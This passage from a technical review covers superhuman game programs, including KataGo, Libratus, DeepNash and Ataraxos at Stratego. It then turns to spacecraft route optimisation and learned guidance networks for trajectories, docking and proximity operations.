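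Poker players had a similar experience, according to Dharna and colleagues. In 2017 the program Libratus often bet far more than the pot, sometimes around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play, but the bets became much more common in high-stakes games afterwards.

### The gap between people and programs in 2026

Ten years after Lee's defeat, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, an open-source program that combines self-play with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Shin won the series 2–1 in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap in every game, worth an estimated 18 points according to Son in the *Korea JoongAng Daily*. Shin had asked for two stones because he thought that people could not win an even game and that three stones would make him the favourite.

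Shin lost the first game. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, but KataGo's second move was one people rarely play. He thought it had lost the program about a point, but it also made a month of preparation useless. He stayed ahead until his 103rd move, when he tried to split two groups of White's stones and the estimated chances favoured KataGo for the first time. He resigned after 245 moves.

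The third game was much more one-sided. According to The Korea Times, Shin won by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. Some analysts had thought beforehand that a top player might need six stones. Shin himself said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two. Three games are too few to settle the size of the gap, though they suggest that it is nearer to two stones than to six for a player who has spent months studying the program. (Players have also beaten KataGo in even games by leading it into unusual positions that it misjudges.)

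Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it took no desperate risks when behind. Its training is a plausible explanation. A value network that learns from self-play estimates the result against an opponent as strong as itself, so it rates a trap that only a tired human would fall into as a bad move. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, partly credited the programs for Shin's win. He said even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years training with AI.

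### Why hidden information breaks ordinary search

Both players in Go see the whole board. In poker and Stratego, each player has information that the other lacks, and a search like AlphaZero's doesn't work because a move doesn't have a value of its own.

Suppose two players compete for a pot of $100. The first holds either a winning or a losing card, with equal probability, and the second cannot see which. The first player may bet $100, and the second must then either call or give up the pot. If the first player does not bet, they win the pot only if they hold a winning card.

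If the first player bets only with winning cards, the second should always give up, and then a bluff with a losing card earns $100. If the first player bluffs with every losing card, the second should always call, and then a bluff loses $100. The value of bluffing therefore depends on how often the first player would bluff, including in hands that were never played.

The stable solution is to bluff with half of the losing cards, while the opponent calls half of the bets. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A bluff earns $100 half of the time and loses $100 the other half, so it averages zero, the same as not betting. A search for the move with the highest value therefore finds a tie. It does not determine that the right proportion is one half, and a player who always breaks the tie the same way becomes easy to beat.

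Guessing the hidden cards does not solve the problem. A program could generate many possible arrangements, search each one as if all the cards were face up, and average the results. It would then assign no value to a move that only uncovers information, because each search already treats that information as known. It would also assign no value to bluffing, because the opponents in its searches can see its cards.

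Earlier programs handled this by reasoning simultaneously about every hand a player might hold. That is possible in Texas hold'em poker, where a player has one of 1,326 two-card hands, but infeasible in the board game Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and can do so in more than 10³³ ways. Stratego players win by capturing the opponent's flag, and they learn the rank of an enemy piece only when it fights.

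### Libratus and DeepNash

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University developed Libratus, which beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game in advance, then refined it by search during each hand. At the end of each day, the professionals received a record of all its cards, including hands it had not had to show, but they still lost by a wide margin.

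DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) plays Stratego without search. It learned from 5.5 billion games of self-play using Regularised Nash Dynamics, which Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes as a repeated three-step process. The program adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, learns a solution to this modified game, and uses that solution as the next reference. The penalty makes the learning converge instead of cycling. The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer* reported that DeepNash learned to bluff and to sacrifice pieces to find out what the opponent had.

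DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon, but most of the leading players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. The team that built the rival program Ataraxos reported both the departures and the championship results, but the losses are still hard to dismiss.

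### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Like AlphaZero, Ataraxos learns entirely from self-play and searches before each move, but its learning and search methods both differ from AlphaZero's.

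Self-play trains two networks together. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, the move network then plays the game, and the result trains both. Neither network can be trained alone, because the quality of a setup depends on how the program plays it.

In games with hidden information, self-play can easily cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. AlphaStar's league dealt with this by keeping old opponents in the training. Ataraxos instead adds a term to its objective that favours random play, and Sokota and colleagues tie the term's strength to the size of the updates. Early in training, both are large, so the policy improves quickly without settling on a predictable pattern. Both then shrink, which allows finer play. The program never became strong if the term weakened too slowly. If it weakened too fast, the program improved rapidly at first but soon became predictable,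 stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

A third network, the belief network, estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues trained it on games between copies of the finished program, where those identities were known. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so that it does not, for example, place the flag twice.

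Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to sample likely arrangements of the enemy pieces. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward from these arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides, and averages the value estimates at the end. The match version ran 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long counting both players' moves, and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

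The program uses the averages to update its policy once more, as it would in training, but for the current position only. The update makes moves with better averages more probable, within limits, and the program draws its move from the new probabilities. Always playing the move with the best average would make it predictable. The search also avoids treating hidden information as known, because the move network that plays both sides in the continuations receives only the information a real player would have.

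Sokota and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure how much each part of the search contributes. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Search, with hidden pieces estimated as if the opponent played at random | 2148 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

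They warn that Elo is an imperfect measure for a game with so much randomness, and the margins of error for the second and third versions overlap slightly. The last result is much clearer. When the search could depart without limit from the move network's policy, the program was far weaker than with no search. The search's estimates assume that both sides will play like the move network, so optimising harder against them produced moves that work only against such an opponent.

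### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. In July 2025 he played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. Sokota and colleagues paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so that he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

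Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% with draws counted as half a win. Top players rarely beat each other by much, because Stratego forces everyone to take risks on incomplete information. If the games had been independent, a program no better than Niemeijer would have done this well less than once in 3,800 series. They were not quite independent, because he was learning as he played, but that should have helped him. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 demonstration games against attendees and lost 2.

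Players noticed that Ataraxos often placed valuable pieces near the front and its flag in a back corner, which people find hard to defend. Its movements revealed little about its pieces. In Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the developers, said that a person may become alarmed when the opponent discovers a valuable piece, whereas Ataraxos does not overreact and give away more. In lost positions it stalled and harassed its opponent, which some players consider rude but its objective did not penalise.

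Ataraxos's self-play training took 16 Nvidia H100 processors one week, and its belief network took four of them another four days. At 2025 rental prices, this costs less than $8,000, excluding earlier experiments and the researchers' time. DeepNash trained on 1,024 nodes of Google's own processors for two to three months, according to the recollection of one of its developers, which would cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Part of the difference comes from Ataraxos's purpose-built simulator, which can update millions of boards a second. Ataraxos also needed far fewer games, 163 million compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion. The two programs have never played each other. DeepMind declined a match because DeepNash's code no longer works.

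The method also works in other games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, the networks alone won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. Niemeijer, who is ranked first in that game as well, came closest, winning 21 games to the program's 26. With search added, the program beat him 31 to 14, even though he had already had 50 games to study its setups. Ataraxos also set records in Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate and see everyone's cards except their own.

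Zhang and Sandholm (2026) reported similar progress with Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Ataraxos trained in a fast simulator that followed the rules exactly. Sokota and colleagues state that using their method outside games also requires such a simulator, but few real negotiations or conflicts have one.

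## Designing a spacecraft's route

Because the laws of orbital motion are known, planners can simulate millions of routes for a spacecraft before launch. They have to decide which bodies the craft will visit, in what order and on what dates, and when it will fire its engine. Some researchers use onboard neural networks for the separate task of correcting the course in flight.

### The cost of a route

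A spacecraft coasts for most of its journey on an orbit around the Sun or a planet. Firing the engine changes its velocity and moves it to a different orbit. Delta-v, written $\Delta v$, is the total of these velocity changes over a mission. It determines how much propellant the craft needs, through the rocket equation:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $v_e$ is the exhaust speed, $m_0$ is the craft's mass before the burn and $m_1$ is its mass afterwards. The burn uses a fraction $1 - e^{-\Delta v / v_e}$ of the initial mass. At an exhaust speed of 3.1 km/s, which is typical of a chemical engine, 1 km/s of delta-v uses about 28% of the initial mass and 2 km/s uses about 48%, because each further 1 km/s uses another 28% of the remaining mass. A craft that needs 6 km/s therefore has only 14% of its initial mass left for the engine, tanks and instruments.

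To find the delta-v of one leg, a planner picks a departure date and an arrival date, which fix the positions of both bodies. Solving Lambert's problem then gives an orbit that connects the two positions in the chosen time. The departure burn must supply the difference between the craft's current velocity and the velocity at the start of that orbit. A computer can do this calculation in a tiny fraction of a second, so a single leg is easy to optimise.

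A craft can also change course without propellant by flying close to a planet, a manoeuvre called a gravity assist. The flyby changes the craft's direction but not its speed relative to the planet. Because the planet is moving, though, the craft's speed relative to the Sun can change a great deal. Jupiter, for example, travels at about 13 km/s. If a craft ahead of it moves in the same direction at 7 km/s, Jupiter catches up at 6 km/s. A flyby that turns the craft's relative velocity by 90° sends it off at $\sqrt{13^2 + 6^2}$, or about 14.3 km/s, relative to the Sun. The craft would have to burn 94% of its mass to make the same change in velocity with the chemical engine.

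The size of the turn, $\delta$, depends on the planet's gravity $\mu$, the relative speed $v_\infty$ and the closest distance to the planet's centre, $r_p$:

$$\delta = 2 \arcsin \left( \frac{1}{1 + r_p v_\infty^2 / \mu} \right)$$

A planet's gravity turns a spacecraft more when the craft passes closer or more slowly. The planner can choose how close the craft passes, but the craft must stay above the planet's surface, so a small planet can barely deflect a fast craft.

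### Why the search is hard

Ten targets can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders. If each of the ten legs can take any of 12 flight times, each order has about 62 billion possible timetables. A computer that checked a million routes a second would need about 7,000 years to check them all. For many missions, planners also have to choose the ten targets from thousands of candidates.

The order of the visits and their dates must be chosen together. A travelling salesman who visits towns by road can look up the distances once, but planets and asteroids keep moving, so the fuel and time needed to go from one to another depend on the date. An order that works very well for a launch in March may be impractical by June.

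Gravity assists make the dates harder to optimise. Moving one flyby by a few days changes the craft's departure direction, and the next planet may no longer be in position when the craft arrives. Each workable alignment of the planets can produce its own local optimum. Izzo, Märtens and Pan (2018) report in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Trends in Spacecraft Guidance Dynamics and Control* that even simple transfers between two planets have several local optima close together.

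### Evolving a timetable

An evolutionary algorithm works on many candidate routes at once. If the order of the planets is settled and only the dates are open, each candidate is a short list of numbers giving the launch day and then the duration of each leg. The algorithm starts with a population of perhaps 50 random candidates, spread over the whole range of dates.

Next it varies them. In a common version called differential evolution, the algorithm makes a rival for each candidate by picking three others and adding part of the difference between two of them to the third. Suppose the three launch on days 100, 400 and 340 and fly for 200, 260 and 240 days. Half of the difference between the last two is 30 days for the launch and 10 days for the flight, so the rival launches on day 130 and flies for 210 days. (Most versions also copy some numbers from the candidate it may replace.)

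The algorithm then scores the rival by adding up the delta-v of its legs. In the selection step, the rival replaces the old candidate only if it needs less delta-v. The cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations.

At first the candidates' dates are years apart, so the differences between them are large and a new candidate can jump from one alignment to another. As the remaining candidates cluster around good dates, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. But the whole population can cluster around a local optimum, and then no differences are large enough to move the search away from it.

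The same approach can search for the order in which to visit targets. In *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Rendezvous Mission Design*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, López Rivera (2024) gave each target a number between 0 and 1, and the craft visited the targets in ascending order. With the numbers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, the craft goes to the second target, then the third, then the first. To keep the search from settling too early, 16 populations of 80 candidates evolved separately and exchanged members after every 500 generations. Results improved a great deal when half the populations started near a rough solution from another method.

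No evolutionary algorithm is best on every trajectory problem, and Izzo and colleagues advise trying several. These algorithms produce a route rather than a policy, so they are not learned planners like the game programs. They have to start the search again for each new set of targets, whereas a trained network can apply the same weights to targets it has never seen.

### Building a route body by body

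Tree search extends a partial route to each body the craft could visit next. A greedy search keeps only the best extension at each step, which fails if an efficient first leg leads to inefficient ones later. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial routes, extends them all, ranks the results and again keeps the best.

Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero combines with a neural network, can also plan a spacecraft's route without any training. Izzo and colleagues describe a test on the Cassini mission, which flew past Venus twice, then Earth and Jupiter, on its way to Saturn. The search found the same sequence of planets, with dates close to those of the real flight.

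### The competition

The Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC) gives every team the same problem and the same scoring formula. The European Space Agency's Advanced Concepts Team proposed the competition in 2005. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which had won the previous edition, designed the problem for the latest one, GTOC13, and released it in October 2025.

Teams had to explore an invented planetary system within 200 years, using a craft with a solar sail and no engine. Each flyby earned points, with a basic value ranging from 0.1 for the innermost planet, Vulcan, to 50 for the outermost. The formula deducted points for fast flybys and for seeing a body repeatedly from a similar direction, and it counted at most 13 flybys of any one body. Without those limits, teams might have scored highest by returning endlessly to one convenient planet. Visiting all ten planets,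 a dwarf planet and at least 13 asteroids or comets earned a 20% bonus.

ESA's *GTOC 13* names a team from Tsinghua University as the winner but gives no details of its method. The third-placed team, TheAntipodes, has published a full account in *Exoplanetary Tour Design with Solar Sails* (Yarndley, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The team first ignored the sail and ran a beam search over gravity assists alone. For every partial tour, the program tried flights to each planet and searched for flight times that required the craft to leave its current planet exactly as fast as it had arrived, since a flyby cannot change that speed. It then rejected flights that needed too sharp a turn or passed too close to the star.

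At each step, one such search kept the 100,000 partial tours with the most points per year, often out of more than a million candidates. The best final tour had not ranked first at every step, so a greedy search would have missed it. Such searches found tours worth 200 to 220 points before bonuses.

The comets had no gravity in the competition's model, so flying past one did not turn the craft towards its next target. The team used Vulcan to turn it instead, because Vulcan has strong gravity and circles the star in about ten days. The craft swung past Vulcan, met a comet and returned to Vulcan for the next turn. This part of the tour included 74 comet flybys. Flybys so near the star are fast, and the speed penalty removed almost half of the whole tour's raw points, but the craft met comets often enough to make up for it.

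The team then added the sail and refined the dates and sail angles with sequential convex programming. This method replaces the problem near the current route with a simpler one that has no inferior local optima, solves it, moves to the new route and repeats. One refinement with 7,803 variables took less than ten seconds on a single processor thread. The method cannot switch to a very different order of bodies, so the result depends on the sequence from the beam search. An attempt to add one more planet at the end failed because the craft would have needed an extra change in velocity of about 62 m/s.

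Finally, a genetic algorithm, another kind of evolutionary algorithm, chose which flybys to count. The tour scored 337.878 with 133 counted flybys. All these stages are conventional optimisation. People also did part of the searching. When refinement could not make a partial tour physically possible, the team identified the move responsible, blocked it and restarted the beam search. Yarndley and colleagues call this process the main bottleneck.

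Earlier entries followed a similar pattern. JPL won the ninth edition in 2017 with a plan to remove 123 pieces of debris in ten missions. The team built databases of the approximate delta-v between all the pieces at closely spaced dates, and finished with a conventional numerical optimiser (Petropoulos, 2017). For the twelfth edition, Armellin, Bellome and colleagues combined beam search with convex optimisation and adjusted some dates by hand (*GTOC 12*, 2024). López Rivera states that every winning entry up to that point used tree search.

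Learned planners have therefore contributed little or nothing to the winning work whose methods are public. The competition format may put them at a disadvantage, because each team has a short time to solve a single problem, while training a network is most useful when many similar problems follow. After the first edition, ESA warned in *GTOC1* (2006) that the score alone cannot establish a method's scientific value.

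### AstroZero

A learned planner has come closest to a winning score on the problem from the eleventh edition, held in 2021. Ten ships leave Earth and fly past asteroids chosen from 83,453 candidates, attaching devices that push the asteroids towards 12 building stations on a ring around the Sun. The score rises with the mass that reaches the worst-supplied station, and falls as the ships' delta-v and the size of the ring increase.

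In *Space Trajectory Planning with a General Reinforcement-Learning Algorithm*, Forestieri and Casalino (2025) of Politecnico di Torino adapted AlphaZero to this problem. Their planner, AstroZero, has no opponent, so its "self-play" consists of practising on routes it plans itself. After each asteroid, it receives a reward equal to the change in the score, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

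AlphaZero chooses from a finite list of moves, but a flight between asteroids can last any length of time. AstroZero's tree therefore branches only on which asteroid comes next. Each time the search reaches a new point in the tree, a conventional optimiser adjusts the flight times for the route so far. These times become final only when the route is complete, because a later choice may make a different arrival date better.

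Forestieri and Casalino also changed the rule that decides which branch to explore. They argue that AlphaZero's rule makes the search commit early to slightly better moves, which works in games with many bad moves but not among asteroids that are almost equally hard to reach. An earlier planner modelled on AlphaZero, tested on no more than 30 pieces of debris, tended to get stuck on poor routes. In AstroZero's rule, the bonus for exploring an asteroid depends more on how often the search has already tried it, and the network's initial estimate matters less as evidence accumulates.

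Training AstroZero took eight days on one workstation with two consumer graphics cards. It used around 4,000 routes, with 200 simulations per choice. The routes were already promising with an untrained network, so some of the performance came from the tree search and the optimiser. Halfway through training, the scores were comparable with those of the top competition entries.

| Planner | Score | Method |
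|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University team | 8,443 | Beam search |
| AstroZero | 8,144 | Trained network and tree search |
| ESA team | 6,360 | Tree search |
| University of Auckland team | 6,170 | Branch and bound |

AstroZero finished 3.5% behind the winner's beam search. Its ships would deliver slightly less mass and use more delta-v, averaging 17.7 km/s each compared with 16.6. AstroZero is second on the paper's leaderboard, although the abstract claims that it surpassed the state of the art.

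Even second place is uncertain. The competition teams submitted complete missions, whereas AstroZero planned one ship's route at a time on a ring of fixed size. The formula for its score assumes that all ten ships do equally well and that their asteroids divide evenly among the stations. Forestieri and Casalino call the resulting score an approximate upper bound. But they let AstroZero choose from only 16,713 of the asteroids, and a wider choice might have improved its routes. They did not run a beam search on the same reduced problem, which would have been the fairest comparison.

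### Learned routing for debris removal

López Rivera tested a network that plans without a tree search over flight times. The test routes ran between pieces of debris from Iridium 33, a satellite destroyed in a collision in 2009. Much of the delta-v (change in velocity) needed to move between pieces goes to turning the plane of the orbit. At 7.5 km/s, a 10° turn takes about 1.3 km/s of delta-v. The Earth's equatorial bulge also makes the planes drift at different rates, so the order of visits that needs the least delta-v changes during the mission.

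The network takes the orbits of all the pieces as input and gives each piece a probability of being the next target. A beam search then uses these probabilities to build likely sequences. A2C did best of the training algorithms compared, though its tours needed 38% more delta-v on average than those from the evolutionary optimiser. PPO's tours needed 92% more. For the final version, López Rivera trained the network on three million simulated missions, each with ten transfers.

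The conventional baseline was a simple rule under which the spacecraft always goes next to the piece whose orbital plane is closest in orientation to its own at the time. López Rivera compared the two on 1,000 missions of each size. The gap in the table is the average extra delta-v relative to the evolutionary optimiser.

| Transfers | Planner | Delta-v (km/s) | Gap | Planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
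| 10 | Network | 106.4 | 32.6% | 0.1 |
| 10 | Simple rule | 122.1 | 50.5% | 2.5 |
| 30 | Network | 573.5 | 616.0% | 3.6 |
| 30 | Simple rule | 208.1 | 50.4% | 8.5 |
| 50 | Network | 1,041.8 | 555.4% | 8.6 |
| 50 | Simple rule | 261.2 | 63.9% | 16.1 |

(The totals are so large partly because the simulated craft has an electric thruster and can refuel whenever its tank is empty.)

With ten transfers, the network beat the simple rule by 13% and planned about 25 times faster. With 30, its routes needed nearly three times as much delta-v as the rule's, and with 50 about four times as much. The network had trained only on missions with ten transfers, and López Rivera recommends training on missions of varying length. More data of the same kind is unlikely to be enough, since tripling the training missions from one million to three million sped up learning but improved the final result only slightly.

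The network's routes needed more delta-v than the evolutionary optimiser's at every size. One of the thesis's conclusions is that the network achieved a lower mission cost, but the 32.6% gap shows the opposite.

Saving two seconds matters little for a single mission with months of preparation, and 33% more delta-v could make that mission impossible. Speed is more useful when planners must compare thousands of possible missions. López Rivera also used a learned routing policy, combined with evolutionary search and convex optimisation, to plan 5,000 scenarios for OSSIE, a vehicle that carries satellites to their separate orbits.

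## Steering spacecraft, drones and balloons with trained networks

A planned route assumes that the engine will fire exactly as commanded and that the craft will be where the plan puts it. In practice, engines push slightly off direction and sometimes shut down for days, and navigation is never exact. Ground controllers usually respond by measuring the orbit, computing a new plan and sending it up. There is no time for this during a landing, and on a small spacecraft's long cruise it can take a lot of staff time.

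A guidance and control network is a policy that makes the corrections on board. During the flight, it repeatedly takes the craft's position, velocity and mass as input and outputs the direction and strength of the thrust. Each command therefore depends on where the craft is now, even if that is far from the original route. These networks are very small. *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (Holt, Origer and Izzo, 2025; journal version 2026) uses three layers of 32 units, about 2,500 weights in all. It compares the two main ways to train such a network: copying optimal trajectories and reinforcement learning.

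### Copying optimal trajectories

Behavioural cloning needs an expert to copy, and in spaceflight the expert is usually a mathematical solution. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s, gives conditions that every optimal trajectory must meet. It pairs each state variable with a second variable, called a costate, which measures how much the remaining cost would change if the state variable changed slightly. The costates of the velocity, $\lambda_v$, determine the best direction for the thrust:

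$$\hat{u} = -\frac{\lambda_v}{\lVert \lambda_v \rVert}$$

The minus sign is there because the engine should change the velocity in the direction that lowers the remaining cost fastest. If the objective is to save fuel, the costates also determine when the engine should be on, and it usually runs at full thrust or not at all.

A planner therefore only has to find the costates at the start, and the equations of motion determine the rest of the flight. This is difficult because a slightly wrong guess can produce a trajectory that ends far from the target. Cloning needs hundreds of thousands of trajectories, and solving for each one from scratch would take far too long.

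Holt and colleagues solved it once per task and then worked backwards. They changed the costates at the target slightly and ran the equations of motion back in time. Each run gives another trajectory that meets Pontryagin's conditions, from a different starting point, with no new search. For a flight from Earth to Mars they generated 350,000 trajectories and sampled each at 100 points, which gave 35 million examples of a state and its correct thrust. Training then reduces the loss

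$$L = (\alpha - \alpha^*)^2 + 1 - \cos\varphi$$

averaged over the examples. Here $\alpha$ is the network's throttle, from 0 to 1, $\alpha^*$ is the optimal throttle, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the network's thrust direction and the optimal one. A network with the right throttle and a direction 10° off has a loss of about 0.015.

### Rewarding an arrival

Reinforcement learning does not need optimal trajectories to learn from. Holt and colleagues trained their second set of networks with PPO on simulated flights, many of them poor. They had to write a reward that was highest for a good arrival. Their obvious first attempt, which subtracted the final errors in position and velocity, failed because the policy often got stuck in a local optimum where it matched the target's velocity while still far from the target.

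Their solution was to make the permitted velocity error grow with the distance from the target:

$$r = -\log \max(\rho, 1) - \log \max(\nu/\rho, 1)$$

Here $\rho$ is the final position error divided by the largest error that counts as an arrival, and $\nu$ is the same ratio for velocity. In one of the tasks, the limits are 924,000 km and 500 m/s. Suppose a flight ends with a position error ten times its limit and a velocity error of 2,000 m/s. The craft loses 2.3 for the distance. The second term is zero because the velocity error is four times its limit, and the distance has raised that limit tenfold. The craft can therefore improve its reward only by getting closer. Once both errors are within their limits, the reward depends on the flight time.

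When the objective is to minimise fuel use, the reward is the negative of the total delta-v. This total includes a short hypothetical transfer from the craft's final position to the target, so a near miss is penalised as extra fuel use. The penalty rises steeply if the engine could not deliver that transfer in the time available.

### What each method lost against the optimum

Holt and colleagues tested both methods on four tasks: a transfer to a circular orbit around the Sun, taken from the eleventh trajectory competition; a flight to Mars; and landings on the asteroid Psyche and comet 67P. The table gives the loss compared with a solution from Pontryagin's principle. Fuel percentages are shares of the craft's remaining mass.

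| Task | Objective | Cloned network | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular orbit | Time | 5.0 days longer (0.30%) | 14.8 days longer (0.91%) |
| Mars | Fuel | 14.5 kg less, but arrived too fast | 23.2 kg more (3.66%) |
| Psyche | Fuel | 0.7 kg more (0.22%) | 5.0 kg more (1.48%) |
| Comet 67P | Fuel | 0.016 kg less, but missed the site | 0.035 kg less |

(For Psyche, the article's text gives losses of 0.12% and 0.84%, but the figures here agree with the masses it lists.)

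Cloning did best on the first and third tasks, where the optimal solution was good and the network reproduced it closely. The small percentages are misleading for Psyche, because most of the craft's mass is not fuel. The optimal landing burned 13.9 kg of fuel and the reinforcement learning policy burned 18.9 kg, 36% more.

On the Mars flight, the cloned network reached the planet's neighbourhood at 1,502 m/s relative to Mars, well above the 1,000 m/s limit. It saved fuel by skipping some of the braking. The reinforcement learning policy arrived at 380 m/s and the optimal solution at 962 m/s, so some of the policy's extra fuel went on braking that the other two still had to do. If each craft used the same engine to remove its remaining velocity, the rocket equation gives rough final masses of 604 kg for the optimal solution, 601 kg for the cloned network and 599 kg for the reinforcement learning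 policy. This estimate ignores the remaining distance and the deadline, but the real gap is probably much smaller than 3.66%.

On the comet landing, by contrast, reinforcement learning did better than cloning. An optimal solution was so hard to find that Holt and colleagues settled for a local optimum, which circled the comet one and a half times in the comet's rotating frame. The clone copied this route but ended 102 m from the landing site, outside the 5 m limit. The reinforcement learning policy found a route with half a revolution, which took 11.6 hours instead of 15.7 and used about 16% less fuel than the expert. Holt and colleagues confirmed the result by using the conventional method to complete the last few metres. A better search would presumably have found this route too, and then the clone could have copied it.

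### Which method copes with disturbances

Holt and colleagues then disturbed the flights, simulating 200 runs for each combination of task, network and disturbance. For the flight to Mars, for example, they shifted the starting position by up to 100,000 km along each axis, or stopped the engine for a week at random times. The table gives the percentage of runs that met both the position and velocity limits, with the cloned network first.

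| Task | Wrong start | Missed thrust | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular orbit | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 93 | 98 / 100 | 84.5 / 98.5 |
| Mars | 4 / 100 | 2.5 / 93.5 | 7.5 / 100 | 0.5 / 87 |
| Psyche | 22 / 100 | 64.5 / 92.5 | 82 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Comet 67P | 100 / 100 | 19 / 96 | 0 / 74.5 | 100 / 100 |

Reinforcement learning did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons and worse in one. Its training flights began from varied starting states and included random changes to the thrust, so its training included recovering from errors. The clone was trained only on trajectories in which every command was correct.

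Some of the gap comes from the particular examples the clones copied. All the Mars examples reached the planet at one fixed time and place, so a delayed clone had no data on where Mars would be. The Mars clone also arrived too fast even without any disturbance, so fragility does not explain all of its low scores. The comet results are harder to explain, because the clone missed the site in the undisturbed flight but passed every run with a wrong start. More varied examples would probably help, and Holt and colleagues suggest cloning first for efficiency and then using reinforcement learning to add robustness.

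### Training for a failed engine

*Reinforcement Learning for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design of Interplanetary Missions* (2020) measured how much the disturbances in training matter. Zavoli and Federici simulated a 1,000 kg craft on a 359-day flight to Mars, divided into 40 steps of about nine days. They trained one policy without disturbances and five others, each with one kind of disturbance. A flight succeeded if it ended within 0.1% of Mars's position and velocity. The last column gives the craft's final mass under each policy on an undisturbed flight. Under the policy trained without disturbances, it was 600.2 kg.

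| Disturbance | Success, trained without it | Success, trained with it | Final mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled forces | 0% | 80.0% | 588.4 |
| Navigation errors | 0% | 70.6% | 591.5 |
| Thrust errors | 8% | 69.0% | 591.4 |
| One missed thrust | 18.8% | 69.8% | 576.0 |
| Up to three in a row | 16.8% | 70.4% | 555.9 |

Without disturbances, the first policy was almost exactly optimal, but it used full thrust for long stretches, which left no thrust in reserve if something went wrong. The other policies kept their thrust below the maximum and approached Mars's orbit early. They therefore used more fuel even when nothing failed, up to 44 kg more for the policy trained for repeated engine failures. Zavoli and Federici point out that they exaggerated the risk, because every training flight for the last two policies included at least one failure.

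In a few of the failed flights, the engine stopped just before arrival, which left no time to make up for the lost thrust. The Mars policy trained by Holt and colleagues succeeded despite missed thrust more often, in 93.5% of runs, but it was allowed a much larger error on arrival. Its velocity could differ from Mars's by 1,000 m/s, while Zavoli and Federici allowed about 22 m/s.

Reinforcement learning is a slow way to find a route for a flight without disturbances. Training took two to three hours, whereas a conventional method found the optimum in seconds.

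### Why a penalty is not a limit

Zavoli and Federici's reward did not penalise a final position error below 0.1%. The undisturbed policy finished with an error of 0.0999%, or about 247,000 km. Flying closer would have used fuel without improving the reward, so the trained policy used almost the whole tolerance. The spacecraft ended with slightly more mass than in the true optimum, partly because the conventional method had to hit the target a million times more precisely.

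If a limit is enforced only by a penalty, a policy that maximises its return will risk breaking the limit whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. *Reinforced Model Predictive Guidance and Control for Spacecraft Proximity Operations* (2025), from Politecnico di Milano, simulates a spacecraft that photographs a tumbling satellite to map it. The spacecraft receives 1 point whenever a photograph improves the map and loses 100 points if it comes within 1.5 m of the satellite or strays beyond 35 m. Suppose that flying closer would earn two extra points on average, with a 1% risk of crossing the inner limit. The expected penalty would be 1 point, so flying closer would have the higher expected return.

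A larger penalty would rule out that trade. But training covers a finite number of situations, so the network may still give a bad command in a new one.

Stricter training reduces violations without eliminating them. *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) describes a docking policy trained with 17 limits, including the width of the approach corridor and a maximum speed that depends on distance. The larger a violation, the more likely it was to end the training run immediately. The policy broke the limits about a third as often as a conventional controller, which minimised squared errors and control effort and could not represent some of the limits. But the policy docked in only 78.7% of runs, while the conventional controller docked in all of them.

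### A predictive controller as a guard

The Milan researchers used a second controller to enforce the limits. The learned policy generates a path for the next stretch of the flight, and a model predictive controller, a standard engineering tool, calculates the thrust. It uses the equations of motion to predict where different sequences of thrusts would take the craft, and searches for the one that stays closest to the path without using too much fuel. The search includes only sequences that stay within the maximum thrust and keep the craft at least 5 m from the satellite. The craft carries out the first ten steps of the best sequence, and then the policy and the controller run again from its new position.

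The 5 m limit is awkward for an optimiser, because the permitted region has a hole in the middle. A path can go round the hole on either side, and each side may have its own local optimum. The researchers replaced the hole with a flat boundary. If $\bar{p}$ is a first guess of the craft's position relative to the satellite, the true position $p$ must satisfy

$$\bar{p} \cdot p \;\geq\; 5\,\lVert \bar{p} \rVert$$

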